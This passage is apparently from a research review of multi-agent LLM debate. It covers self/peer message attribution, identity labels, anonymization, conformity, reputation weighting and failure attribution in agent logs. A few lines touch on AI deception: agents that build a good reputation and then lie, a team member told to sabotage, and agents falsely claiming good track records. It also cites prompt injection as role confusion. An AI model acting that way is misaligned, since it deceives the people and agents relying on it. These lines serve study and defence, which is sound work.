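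The way a program presents the earlier conversation also matters. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, simulated conversations between a client with an invented personality and a model that gave advice. They stored every turn under its speaker's fixed name, then relabelled the turns for each agent, marking its own as "self" and the other's as "partner". Compared with a standard transcript, this made the clients' accounts of their own worries and feelings more stable, and human reviewers found no echoing. The fix is easy but probably incomplete, since Shekkizhar and colleagues also gave each agent its own version of the conversation, and their agents still echoed.

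In an ordinary debate, A, B and C all have the same role, so they can't swap roles. If C adopts 236 after reading A's answer, it has changed its answer but isn't echoing. The risk of echoing is greater when copies have different jobs. A moderator might start solving the sum itself, or a debater told to defend 236 might start arguing for 246. Most debates end after two or three rounds, which is earlier than echoing usually began in the negotiations, although a single round can contain several long answers.

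### Telling one's own text from a peer's

Even a copy that keeps its role may lose track of which answer is its own, although the assistant tag marks that answer. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge whose text they are reading largely by its style and not by its role tag. Style is usually a good guide in a chat with one person, because people and models write differently, but in a debate among copies every answer is in the same style. A copy that relies on style could therefore mistake another copy's working for its own and trust it as much.

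Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models can tell who wrote a message when style offers no clue. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and showed each one to a model three times, once as the model's own message, once as the user's and once as the system's, then asked the model who had written it. Only the tag and its formatting differed.

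Only seven of 25 open-weight models recognised the messages tagged as their own, meaning they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those messages than for others. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the rest. Five of the seven recognised their messages only after reasoning. Models that scored higher on hard science questions were no better at this, so a more capable model won't necessarily keep track of its own messages.

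Li and colleagues also found that in 13 of the 25 models, including all seven that recognised their own messages, the internal numbers for a text differed distinctly when it had the assistant tag. When they removed this difference from six of the models, those models stopped claiming their own messages. When they added it to a user's message, the models became more likely to claim that message.

Recognition could also depend on formatting. The chat format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. Without this block, the probability that the model claimed its own messages fell from 79% to 10%, although it still recognised 63% of them if it could reason first. Models also didn't always use what they could recognise. Li and colleagues tested them on a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written an earlier message. Two of the seven models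 didn't distinguish the sources in the game, even though they could when asked directly.

This is the closest existing test to A's situation, and most of the models failed it. It didn't include closed models such as Claude or Gemini, which may do better. It was also easier than a debate in one way, because each message had a single source. In Du and colleagues' debates, B's and C's answers arrive in the same user message, so even a model that reads tags perfectly couldn't use them to tell B from C.

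### Whether models recognise their own writing

Other researchers have tested whether models can recognise their own writing without any tag. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls the question contested and cites studies on both sides.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) report one of the negative results in *Know Thyself?*. They tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could recognize their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right 82% of the time on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts. Asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they did about as well as chance. At least 94% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model,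 although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to test design. They tried several designs on 13 to 21 models. Models did better when they picked their own text out of a pair than when they judged one text alone. Most scores moved closer to chance when models judged a single text.

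The models also tended to claim whichever text they considered better. This looks like excellent self-recognition when the other author is a much weaker model, but it pushes accuracy below chance when the other author is stronger. Most models still did somewhat better than chance on pairs when the other author was about equally capable, so quality doesn't fully explain their accuracy. Models may also react to their own writing without being able to identify it. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models are less uncertain about the next token after reading their own text than after reading another model's.

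None of this would help A tell its own first answer from B's. In these tests, the other text came from a different model or a person, but A and B run the same model on the same question with the same settings. Any given answer in round 0 is therefore equally likely to come from either, and A could only guess which was its own, even if it recognised the model's style perfectly.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models might also recognise their output by checking whether it fits what they had intended to write. That wouldn't help A either, because B's answer came from the same input and would fit just as well. From round 1 onwards, the answers can contain clues, such as a remark that "both other agents got 246", which only A could have written. Before that, A needs a tag or a name to tell the answers apart.

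A model's ability to recognise its own style could matter more in a mixed team, where a judge might favour a debater running on the same model. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers from many models. Two of the three moved their own answers up the ranking, most clearly when the training resembled the judging task.

### Telling who a message addresses

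Most research on identifying addressees studies conversations between people. For *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), Inoue, Lala and colleagues recorded real three-person conversations in Japanese. Only 75 of the 387 turns addressed a particular person, so always answering "nobody in particular" would have been right 80.6% of the time. GPT-4o, given each turn and the five before it, was right 80.9% of the time.

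GPT-4o named the right person in only nine of the 75 turns. It succeeded when a speaker asked "What do you think, Ochi-san?" but missed a question about Nagoya meant for the person who had been about to recommend that city. Adding estimates of where the speaker was looking reduced its accuracy to 75.2%. The model is now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Whether address is explicit or implicit probably still matters. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, notes that models have particular trouble when speakers don't make the addressee explicit. Agents don't lose much by working without audio or video. On recordings of people talking in groups, *BEARING* (2026) reports that models identified the addressee about as accurately from a transcript alone as from any richer input, within around one point.

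In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) created 40 conversations in a virtual room, each with two simulated people and one agent. A script fixed whom each line addressed, and a language model wrote the line. Of the 1,200 turns, 880 had a clear addressee and 320 were deliberately ambiguous. The agent had to respond to lines addressed to it and otherwise stay silent.

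On the clear turns, Qwen3.6 made the right choice 99.5% of the time and Mistral Small 3.2 98.6%. Nemotron 3 did much worse, responding to 61.9% of the lines that were clearly for the other person, including one that began "Fair enough, Robin". The researchers therefore left Nemotron 3 out of the later comparisons.

On the ambiguous turns, they tested the effect of telling the agent which way the speaker was facing:

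| Ambiguous turns | Qwen3.6, without → with this information (% right) | Mistral Small 3.2, without → with this information (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker faced the addressee | 56.0 → 99.5 | 70.0 → 96.5 |
| Speaker faced someone else | 55.0 → 9.2 | 62.5 → 11.7 |

Both models usually followed the direction even when it was misleading. Al-Ratrout and colleagues then warned Qwen that people may look away from the person they are addressing, and told it to rely on the conversation if the two conflicted. It still followed the direction in 81.7% of the misleading cases, down from 90.8%.

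This is less of a failure than it seems, because four human readers did no better than chance on a sample of the ambiguous lines. The wording gave the models almost no other evidence of the addressee. In groups of agents, models will probably also follow an explicit statement about the addressee when the text leaves it open. A header naming the recipient should therefore help, but a wrong header would probably mislead them.

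In a debate, it can be unclear who a remark is addressed to, which is seldom a problem in conversations between people. Suppose B writes "your value for 15 × 21 is wrong" to A, which wrote 305, and the program pastes this into the inputs of both A and C. C has to identify its own earlier answer and use it to work out that "your" refers to another copy. The simulated conversations didn't test this, because they had only two people and an agent, and the agent only had to decide whether to respond.

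### Remembering who said what

Agents that work together for weeks can't keep every message in the context window, so they need a memory system that stores the conversation and finds the relevant parts. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on long workplace discussions among simulated users, whose messages GPT-5 wrote. Each question came from a particular user, and the right answer could depend on who asked. For example, "token" means a piece of text to someone working on language models and a login credential to someone designing a computer system.

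The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. A plain keyword search over the original messages scored 43.2% and beat four of the five memory systems made for agents. The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a basic search system had failed to answer, so the small gap between the best system and keyword search is more informative than the scores themselves.

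Most errors occurred because a system didn't find the relevant message. Yang and colleagues argue that these systems, which were designed for a single user, lose information about speakers and threads when they condense messages into separate facts. Questions about decisions the group later changed were especially hard, and no system answered more than 28% of them correctly. One system, Mem0, stored new statements next to outdated ones and scored under 5%.

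A short debate fits in the context window and doesn't need this kind of memory. For longer projects, the results are a good reason to keep the original messages with their senders' names, even if agents normally read summaries. The task might be harder with copies of one model, because they lack the simulated users' distinct writing styles and a stored message without a name would give fewer clues to its author. But it might also be easier in one way, since copies are less likely to use the same word in different senses.

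### The missing test

None of these studies measured how accurately a copy identifies who is speaking and to whom in a debate among identical copies. Research on assistants in groups doesn't fill this gap. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants whose work came to involve additional people, but excluded studies in which only AI agents interact.

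The test would take little extra work, because the program running the debate already has a record of who wrote what. After each round, it could copy A's input into a separate request and add a question about whether A or a peer wrote a given passage. That would keep the question from influencing the debate. If half the passages were A's, guessing would be right half the time. Researchers could repeat the test with names, with numbers and with no labels, and swap A's answer with B's in some runs to see whether the model relies on the label.

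Researchers should also test whether copies use information about who wrote each message, since two of Li and colleagues' models could identify their own messages but didn't use this in the game. For example, the program could tell copy A to recheck its own multiplication, and the researchers could see whether it reworked its own figure or copy B's. To test whether copies can tell who is being addressed, the program could send "your 305 should be 315" to all three. The researchers would then count how often the copy that wrote 305 treated the correction as meant for it, and how often the other two did so by mistake.

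## Should debaters be told who wrote each message?

Labels that show who wrote each answer help a copy follow a debate, but they can also change how much weight it gives an answer. Suppose A has answered 236 to a multiplication problem and B has answered 246. The debate has worked if A switches because B's multiplication is right, but not if A would have switched to any answer labeled "another agent", whatever the arithmetic. The simplest remedy is to remove the labels, which is called anonymization. But when some agents are more reliable than others, a debater that doesn't know whose answer it is reading can't give the more reliable agents more weight.

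### How a label can outweigh a belief

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue for removing names. They look at what an agent does after reading a message from a peer that disagrees with it. They define conformity as the probability that the agent's next answer matches the peer's previous one, and obstinacy as the probability that the agent repeats its own. The two needn't add up to one, because the agent can also switch to a third answer.

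To explain the gap between them, they extend their earlier points model, so that the points an answer gains when an agent reads it depend on whether the label says "you" or "another agent". Suppose an agent starts with a points for its own answer, b points for its peer's answer and S points in total. Reading its own answer again adds u points, and reading the peer's adds v, so the new total is T = S + u + v. Each answer's probability is still its share of the points, so

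conformity = (b + v)/T and obstinacy = (a + u)/T.

Subtracting one from the other splits the gap into two parts:

conformity − obstinacy = (b − a)/T + (v − u)/T.

The belief part, (b − a)/T, depends on how much the agent already favoured each answer, while the identity part, (v − u)/T, depends only on the labels.

Suppose A has 3 points for its own answer and 2 for B's, and the labels give A's answer a weight of 1 and B's a weight of 3. The new total is 9, so A follows B with probability (2 + 3)/9 = 5/9 and keeps its own answer with probability (3 + 1)/9 = 4/9. The first probability exceeds the second by 1/9, which is the sum of a belief part of −1/9 and an identity part of +2/9. The labels therefore make A more likely to follow B, although it had more points for its own answer. If both answers had a weight of 2, A would keep its answer with probability 5/9.

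An experimenter can't see these points directly, but can estimate the identity part by running the debate with and without labels. Copies of one model draw their first answers from the same distribution, so over many disagreements an agent is as likely as its peer to have the less favoured answer. The belief parts then cancel out, and the average gap without labels should be zero. Choi and colleagues subtract the gap without labels from the gap with labels and call the result the identity bias coefficient. It is positive when labels shift agents toward their peers' answers and negative when labels shift them toward their own.

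### What changed when the labels went

The standard prompt introduces one answer with "This was your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's opinion. The anonymized prompt calls them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order. Choi and colleagues tested both prompts with five models on four tests, using five copies of the model that each read one peer's answer. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, and one was close to zero.

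These are the results on medical exam questions:

| Model | Followed the peer, with labels (%) | Kept own answer, with labels (%) | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 54.3 | 39.2 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 48.6 | −0.082 | −0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 27.4 | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 | 19.2 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8 | 38.2 | 0.236 | 0.036 |

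Qwen2.5-32B gave up its own answer four times in five when the prompt labelled which one was its own, and about half the time without labels, which is a very large effect for a few words in a prompt. Llama's result is harder to interpret. Without labels, a copy has no way to favour its own answer, so the gap of −0.157 in that condition probably reflects noise in these figures. Seven of the 18 positive coefficients are 0.1 or smaller and wouldn't mean much individually, but it would be surprising for so many to be positive by chance.

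Anonymization also reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one 64.3% less often, and corrected a wrong answer after reading a right one 14.9% less often. These are relative reductions, so if the model had switched from a right answer in 70 of 100 disagreements and corrected a wrong one in 88 of 100, those numbers would fall to about 25 and 75.

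In one published exchange, copies of Llama3.1-8B were asked about a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. The first copy correctly chose a temporary lactase deficiency. Its peer blamed the lactose in the baby's milk, which supports the same answer, but then picked fructose intolerance. The first copy kept the right answer when the messages had no labels, but with labels it reasoned its way to the right answer again, noted the other agent's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. In another exchange, a copy that had labels wrote "I mentioned" about a claim that only its peer had made, so labels didn't always prevent a copy from mistaking its peer's text for its own. Both cases were hand-picked, and the model ran at temperature 1, so a second run might have gone differently.

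Even so, overall accuracy hardly changed, which fits the martingale result for identical copies. The drop in harmful switches suggests that accuracy should rise on disputed questions, but there may be too few of these to affect the overall figure. Anonymizing a debate among copies will probably reduce unjustified changes of answer, but it may not improve accuracy.

The two prompts differ in more than their labels, which weakens the claim that identity alone causes the effect. Both end with an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions". In the standard prompt, that phrase follows the section on other agents, so a copy could reasonably read it as an instruction to weigh the peer's answer and set its own aside. In the anonymized prompt, it refers to both answers. The order also changes from fixed to random. The coefficient therefore measures the effect of all these changes together, which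 matters for the theory but not much for a developer who only wants a better prompt.

The bias was larger in the second round than in the first. Qwen2.5-7B showed less bias with four peers than with one on all four tests, although the paper's main text says the bias can compound as peers are added. In most debates, each agent sees messages from several peers, so the single-peer figures may overstate the bias in ordinary use.

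### When a label is worth having

Knowing who wrote each message helps a debater when it indicates how reliable the message is. Suppose two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time, the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The odds that the better agent is right are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. A debater who knows the two records should therefore be 86% confident in the better agent's answer, while one who sees two anonymous answers can judge them only by their arguments. If both agents are right 70% of the time, the odds are even, and knowing who gave which answer doesn't help.

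Batra and colleagues, whose debates among three copies were described earlier, tested whether models respond to this kind of information. They showed a model its own previous answer, a peer's conflicting answer, and a short description of the peer. The description gave the peer's status (a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public) and its track record on similar questions (strong, poor or unknown). The model then had to answer without writing any reasoning. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds that the model chose the peer's answer over its own.

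| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor track record to a strong one | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| From ordinary person to professor | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
| From no description to a professor with a poor record | × 0.8 | × 0.4 | × 0.4 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, as it should. A professor with a poor record did no better than an ordinary person with a poor record, and did clearly worse with Llama. The contrast between "poor" and "strong" may be sharper than the one between "ordinary" and "professor", so Batra and colleagues also equalised the size of the two changes inside the models. Track record still had 1.4 to 14.3 times the effect of status, depending on the model.

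However, the track records were invented. The experiment shows that models will act on a statement about reliability, and they would presumably act on a false one too. If agents could describe their own records, an unreliable agent could gain influence by claiming a good one. The program running the debate should therefore write any description of an agent's record, using results it has checked.

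Debaters can also be told how easily each peer gives in. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on six open models a ranking of their peers by sycophancy, meaning how readily each peer agreed with a view that conflicted with its own. Such a ranking could help a debater discount agreement from a peer that agrees with everyone.

### Models often ignore what they know about a source

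A stated record is easy to use because someone has already summed it up. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models the raw history instead. They argue that an agent that can't check a claim should consider who is making it. In their test, a model saw how two peers, one always right and one always wrong, had answered five earlier questions, then read the peers' answers to a new one.

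The researchers trained small models on this task, then reversed the peers' behaviour, so that the previously reliable peer gave the wrong answer and the previously unreliable one gave the right answer. A model that relied on the peers' history should have done very badly. But on competition maths, when the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 86.5% to 83.8% for Llama 3.2-3B, because the models mostly ignored the history and judged the new answers. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7% and 32.4% respectively.

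Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn whom to trust. The result also offers some support for anonymization, because the models usually found the right answer from the reasoning alone when one of the peers had it. They relied more on the history when the peers gave only their answers. In that case the reversal lowered Qwen's maths score by 10.8 points, although Llama's score rose.

The history was more useful when the model first read it alone and wrote a profile of each peer, then received the new question with the profiles. Without any training, this raised accuracy on the same maths questions from 56.7% to 67.6% for Qwen and from 48.7% to 59.4% for Llama. The test favours this method because following the reliable peer guaranteed a right answer. The advantage would be smaller with peers that are right 80% and 70% of the time, and five earlier questions would be far too few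 to show which was more reliable.

Even telling a team which agent is best may not help much. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. They told each team which member had the most expertise on the problem, based on the models' actual results, and optimised the wording of that message. The teams still scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than the expert, depending on the benchmark. With the largest shortfall, a team whose expert scored 80% would score 47%.

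The transcripts suggest why. Teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and the more they compromised, the worse they did. Larger teams also did worse. Compromising did give teams some protection against sabotage, and a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. A team that learned to defer to its expert might lose that protection if the label identifying the expert were wrong.

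This is consistent with the track-record experiment, because a description can shift every agent's first reaction and still have little effect on the group's final decision. Batra and colleagues measured how a description immediately affected one model's choice, while Pappu and colleagues measured the effect that remained after four rounds of discussion among four models.

### Popularity can pass for reliability

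When agents keep the same names across discussions, models can also pick up cues that have nothing to do with being right. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. In the prompt, they gave each model a preference for one fruit and told it that another speaker preferred the other fruit.

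In one version, the prompt also included a made-up history of two earlier meetings, about a meeting time and the colour of a wall. A participant called agent_57 spoke first in both, others agreed, and the proposals won by 15 votes to 4 and 16 to 3. Four of the six models followed agent_57 on the fruit more often than a speaker who hadn't appeared in the history. Other participants' approval had given agent_57 influence on an unrelated question.

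Some of that influence extended to a different speaker wearing the same color. The prompt mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, and then another speaker, wearing either green or yellow, gave an opinion. Three models followed the speaker in green more often, one followed the speaker in yellow more often, and two never followed either. The result is weak, but it shows why a label should contain as little as possible beyond what the debater needs.

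Names can affect the writer as well as the reader. Four of the six models switched to their peers' choice more often when the prompt said their vote would be visible under their name than when it said the ballot was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to this, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. So a debate prompt may produce some agreement just by telling agents their names and saying that everyone will see their answers. All of these votes were about trivial matters of taste, and models may be harder to sway on arithmetic.

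A debate among copies could give one copy the same kind of false status. If A happened to be in the majority on the last few questions, a shared history would show B and C repeatedly agreeing with it. Their agreement would be weak evidence of A's accuracy.

### Do copies favour their peers' text or their own?

A second experiment by Batra and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that labels favour peers. They took prompts from the first round of debate in which a peer disagreed with the reader, and swapped the two texts under their labels without changing the wording. In the arithmetic example, A would see B's working, ending in 246, labelled as its own last opinion, and its own working, ending in 236, labelled as B's.

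Labelling a text as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model chose that text's answer by about 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B (increases of 0.75, 1.09 and 1.30 logits, the unit of log-odds). Moving the model's own text from after the peers' answers to before them changed the result by at most 0.03 logits, so position doesn't explain the effect.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both studies tested. Choi and colleagues found that labels made it favour its peer more on all four tests, and Batra and colleagues found that labelling a text "yours" tripled the odds that the model chose it.

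One study removed labels and the other swapped them, but that difference is unlikely to explain the conflict. Identical copies produce interchangeable first answers, so the program could just as well have produced the prompt with A's and B's texts swapped. With the labels in place, Llama followed its peer more often than it kept its own answer on every test that Choi and colleagues ran. If text generally had more influence when labeled as a peer's, swapping the labels should have revealed that too.

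The number of peers may explain some of the difference. Each copy had one peer in the first study and two in the second, and Qwen2.5-7B's preference for peers shrank, but didn't reverse, when it had four. The questions also differed. Most of Batra and colleagues' questions concern moral judgment or safety, where a model might hold its position more firmly than on a medical exam.

The most likely explanation is that the studies read the answer at different points. Choi and colleagues let the copies write out their reasoning and counted their final answers, while Batra and colleagues forced a choice before the model had written anything. When Llama's answer changed during a debate, this kind of early choice matched the final answer only 52.4% of the time, compared with 97% when the answer stayed the same. So Llama may at first favour whichever answer is labelled as its own, then persuade itself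 of the peer's answer as it writes. The copy in the diarrhoea example did something like this, reaching its own answer again before dropping it in the last few lines. The fruit votes also fit this explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B had to answer there without any reasoning, and in the basic tests it ignored its peers completely.

This explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could collect a few thousand disagreements between copies of Llama-3.1-8B and show the model each pair of texts three times, once with the original labels, once with the labels swapped and once without labels. The rest of the prompt would stay the same, including a closing instruction to consider both answers, and each text would come first in half of the trials. The researchers would record the model's forced choice immediately after it read the prompt, and its written answer after it had reasoned. They could then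 repeat the test with two and four peers, and report results for medical, moral and safety questions separately.

If the forced choices favoured the text labelled as the model's own and the written answers favoured the peer's, timing would explain the conflict. If both favoured the model's own text, the wording of the standard prompt probably caused the earlier preference for peers. If both favoured the peer's, the cause would have to be the questions or the number of peers, and the repeated tests would show which. The written answers matter most to a developer because the other copies read them and the program counts them.

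### Hiding names from debaters and keeping them in the log

The program can show the debaters unnamed answers and still record each author in its log, as in Microsoft's example, so anonymization doesn't have to make a debate harder to trace.

Hiding who wrote each message takes more than deleting names. In Du and colleagues' set-up, a copy's own answer sits under the assistant tag, which reveals its author, so the program would have to move it into the user message with the others. Remarks about other agents' answers can also reveal who wrote a message. In the anonymized debates, copies referred to "Agent 1" and "Agent 2", and if the program shuffles the answers before the next round, those references can point to the wrong text. It would be safer to give each copy a random letter for the whole debate, without telling it which letter is its own, and to record in the log which copy has which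 letter.

The remaining drawback of anonymity is that debaters can't weigh a message by its author's reliability. This doesn't matter for identical copies with the same prompt, because they all have the same chance of being right. Any difference between their records is luck. A copy that is right 70% of the time will get nine or more out of ten questions right about 15% of the time, and five or fewer about as often. Showing those scores to the other copies would mislead them.

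In mixed teams, or when agents have different tools or information, anonymity can hide useful information about the sender. Choi and colleagues tested for this loss by giving copies of Qwen2.5-7B different personas and asking medical questions. Anonymization reduced agreement with the "doctor" and with a general assistant by a third each. But the two personas were about equally accurate, so there was no difference in expertise to hide. The published rates are also consistent with as few as 23 disagreements for one persona and 14 for the other. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when agents differ in expertise.

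A system can avoid the problem by using reliability in the final count, where the debaters never see it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for debates that may include malicious agents. A simple weighted vote is risky because an agent can behave well until it has a good reputation and then start to lie. In the paper's example, seven agents out of ten give the right centre of a circle, but three dishonest ones with excellent records outweigh them. MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's past record according to the quality of its current answer, which it estimates partly from agreement with other agents and partly with a small checking model. It also limits the total influence of agents that run on the same model.

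On competition maths, MiniRep scored 66.75% without an attack, 7.5 points more than the best alternative. Under attack, it scored 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. On the other tasks, its results without an attack were mixed. The method doesn't change the discussion, so a persuasive agent with a low weight can still convince the others before the votes are counted.

The program could also use reliability to decide whose messages each agent reads. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, gave six agents one passage each. Only two passages contained evidence for the answer, and the same two agents held the evidence throughout. A selection program learned from 40 questions which peers were worth consulting, then either kept or lost that memory for the next 40. With the memory, the share of choices that went to another agent holding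 evidence was 4.9 percentage points higher for agents running on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points higher for those running on Gemma-4-31B.

The answers didn't detectably improve. On a 0 to 100 scale of overlap with the correct answer, the change was −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both margins of error include zero. Choosing a better source helps only if the reader makes good use of it, and here the agents passed on their answers without any reasoning. The study was also small, with 12 repetitions per model on the same questions, so it could have missed a gain of half a point. The selection program learned from the correct answers, which a real system usually won't have.

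A developer with a mixed team could also show each agent's accuracy record instead of its name, for example by heading an answer "from an agent that was right on 81 of 100 similar questions". This would give debaters the cue that swayed all three models Batra and colleagues tested, without a professional title or a history of popularity. It would work only if the program listed each debater's own earlier answer in the same way, with a score and no hint of who wrote it.

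## Can a wrong answer be traced to the message that caused it?

A log that correctly names the sender of each message can show that C answered 246 in round 0, read 236 from both A and B, and then answered 236 itself, but not whether A's message or B's changed C's answer, or whether C would have changed it on a second attempt anyway. To look for the cause, a person or a model can read the log and judge which message was responsible, or change a message, rerun the debate from that point and see whether the error comes back. Reading the log takes little effort but is unreliable, even when the best current models do it. Rerunning the debate gives much better evidence, but it takes many runs, and changing one message at a time fails when two messages contain the same error, because the unchanged one can still cause it.

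### Reading the log for the culprit

Tracing a wrong answer to the message that caused it is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other is a hand-built system that browses the web and opens files, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

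Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with everything before it unchanged. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts labeled these errors by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. They didn't rerun the tasks with the steps corrected, so the labels are their judgments about what would have happened.

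GPT-4o then tried to match the experts. It named the responsible agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5%), and the decisive step most often when it went through the log step by step until it found a mistake (14.2%). Random guessing finds the step 11.6% of the time, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at this. All three figures are averages over the short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

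Models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer closed models on Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports results for a model with only 9 billion parameters that learned the task together with the program that runs it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model identify which earlier steps each step relied on, then check whether that step used them faithfully. The check is meant to distinguish the agent that introduces an error from those that pass it on. In one case, a program correctly found the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer.

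| Method | Short logs, agent (%) | Short logs, step (%) | Long logs, agent (%) | Long logs, step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
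| *CoEvo-RSI* | 62.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 29.3 |
| BLADE | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |

The GPT-4o and BLADE rows come from tests that didn't supply the correct answer. The best methods now find the decisive step in about half of the short logs and at most 40% of the long ones. The long-log figures for GPT-5.6 and Claude are rough because they appear to come from only 28 logs, so each log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Prompting a capable model isn't always enough. In *CoEvo-RSI*, five recent open models given only a plain request found the decisive step in 3–12% of the long logs.

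Most of these systems divide a job among agents with different roles, so knowing which agent made an error can help a developer decide what to repair. It helps much less in a debate among copies. If A made the mistake in 15 × 21, another copy of the same model would be just as likely to make it, so replacing A wouldn't help. The developer needs to know which message caused the error.

Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE on DyLAN, a debate-based system, using failures that researchers had created by planting an error. BLADE identified the right agent in 59.2% of cases and the right turn in 56.6%. A simpler method, which repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake, also found the right turn in 56.6% of cases, so checking how agents used their sources gave no clear advantage on debates.

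### What the reader of a log can't see

Tracing an error is difficult partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed for this reason. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that also records every agent's complete input, its instructions and the design of the system. With this information, a model that read the whole log found the decisive step 28% of the time, compared with 16% when it had only the agents' outputs. Its accuracy at naming the agent responsible rose from 51% to 62%.

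When the attribution method could also rerun the system from a suspected step, its step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. This may be because it reran only the steps it had already flagged from the log.

People don't fully agree on which agent is to blame either, partly because blame depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose A writes 305 for 15 × 21, and a moderator whose job is to check the arithmetic lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, A made the decisive error, since correcting its figure would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues' definition places the error with the moderator, because the group could still have recovered until the moderator missed the mistake. Both answers are reasonable, but a method's score on a benchmark that uses one definition is weak evidence of how well it would do under the other.

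### Why planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes how this was done for the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. The researchers took successful runs, planted an error at one step in each and kept only those that then failed, so each label marks a tested cause of the failure.

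In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a log by their words and word fragments. It found 90.9% of the faulty steps in the text runs of Who&When Pro, where the errors were planted. When they trained it afresh on natural failures from TraceElephant, it found 27.1%. It had 6,257 planted failures to work with but only 218 natural ones, which may explain part of the gap.

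Another explanation, from Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), is that planted errors leave clues in the text. In 311 runs of one agent that plays text games, a simple classifier picked the faulty step every time, even though it looked at each step in isolation and so couldn't trace an error from one step to another. In 310 of those runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error because of how the benchmark's makers had resumed the run.

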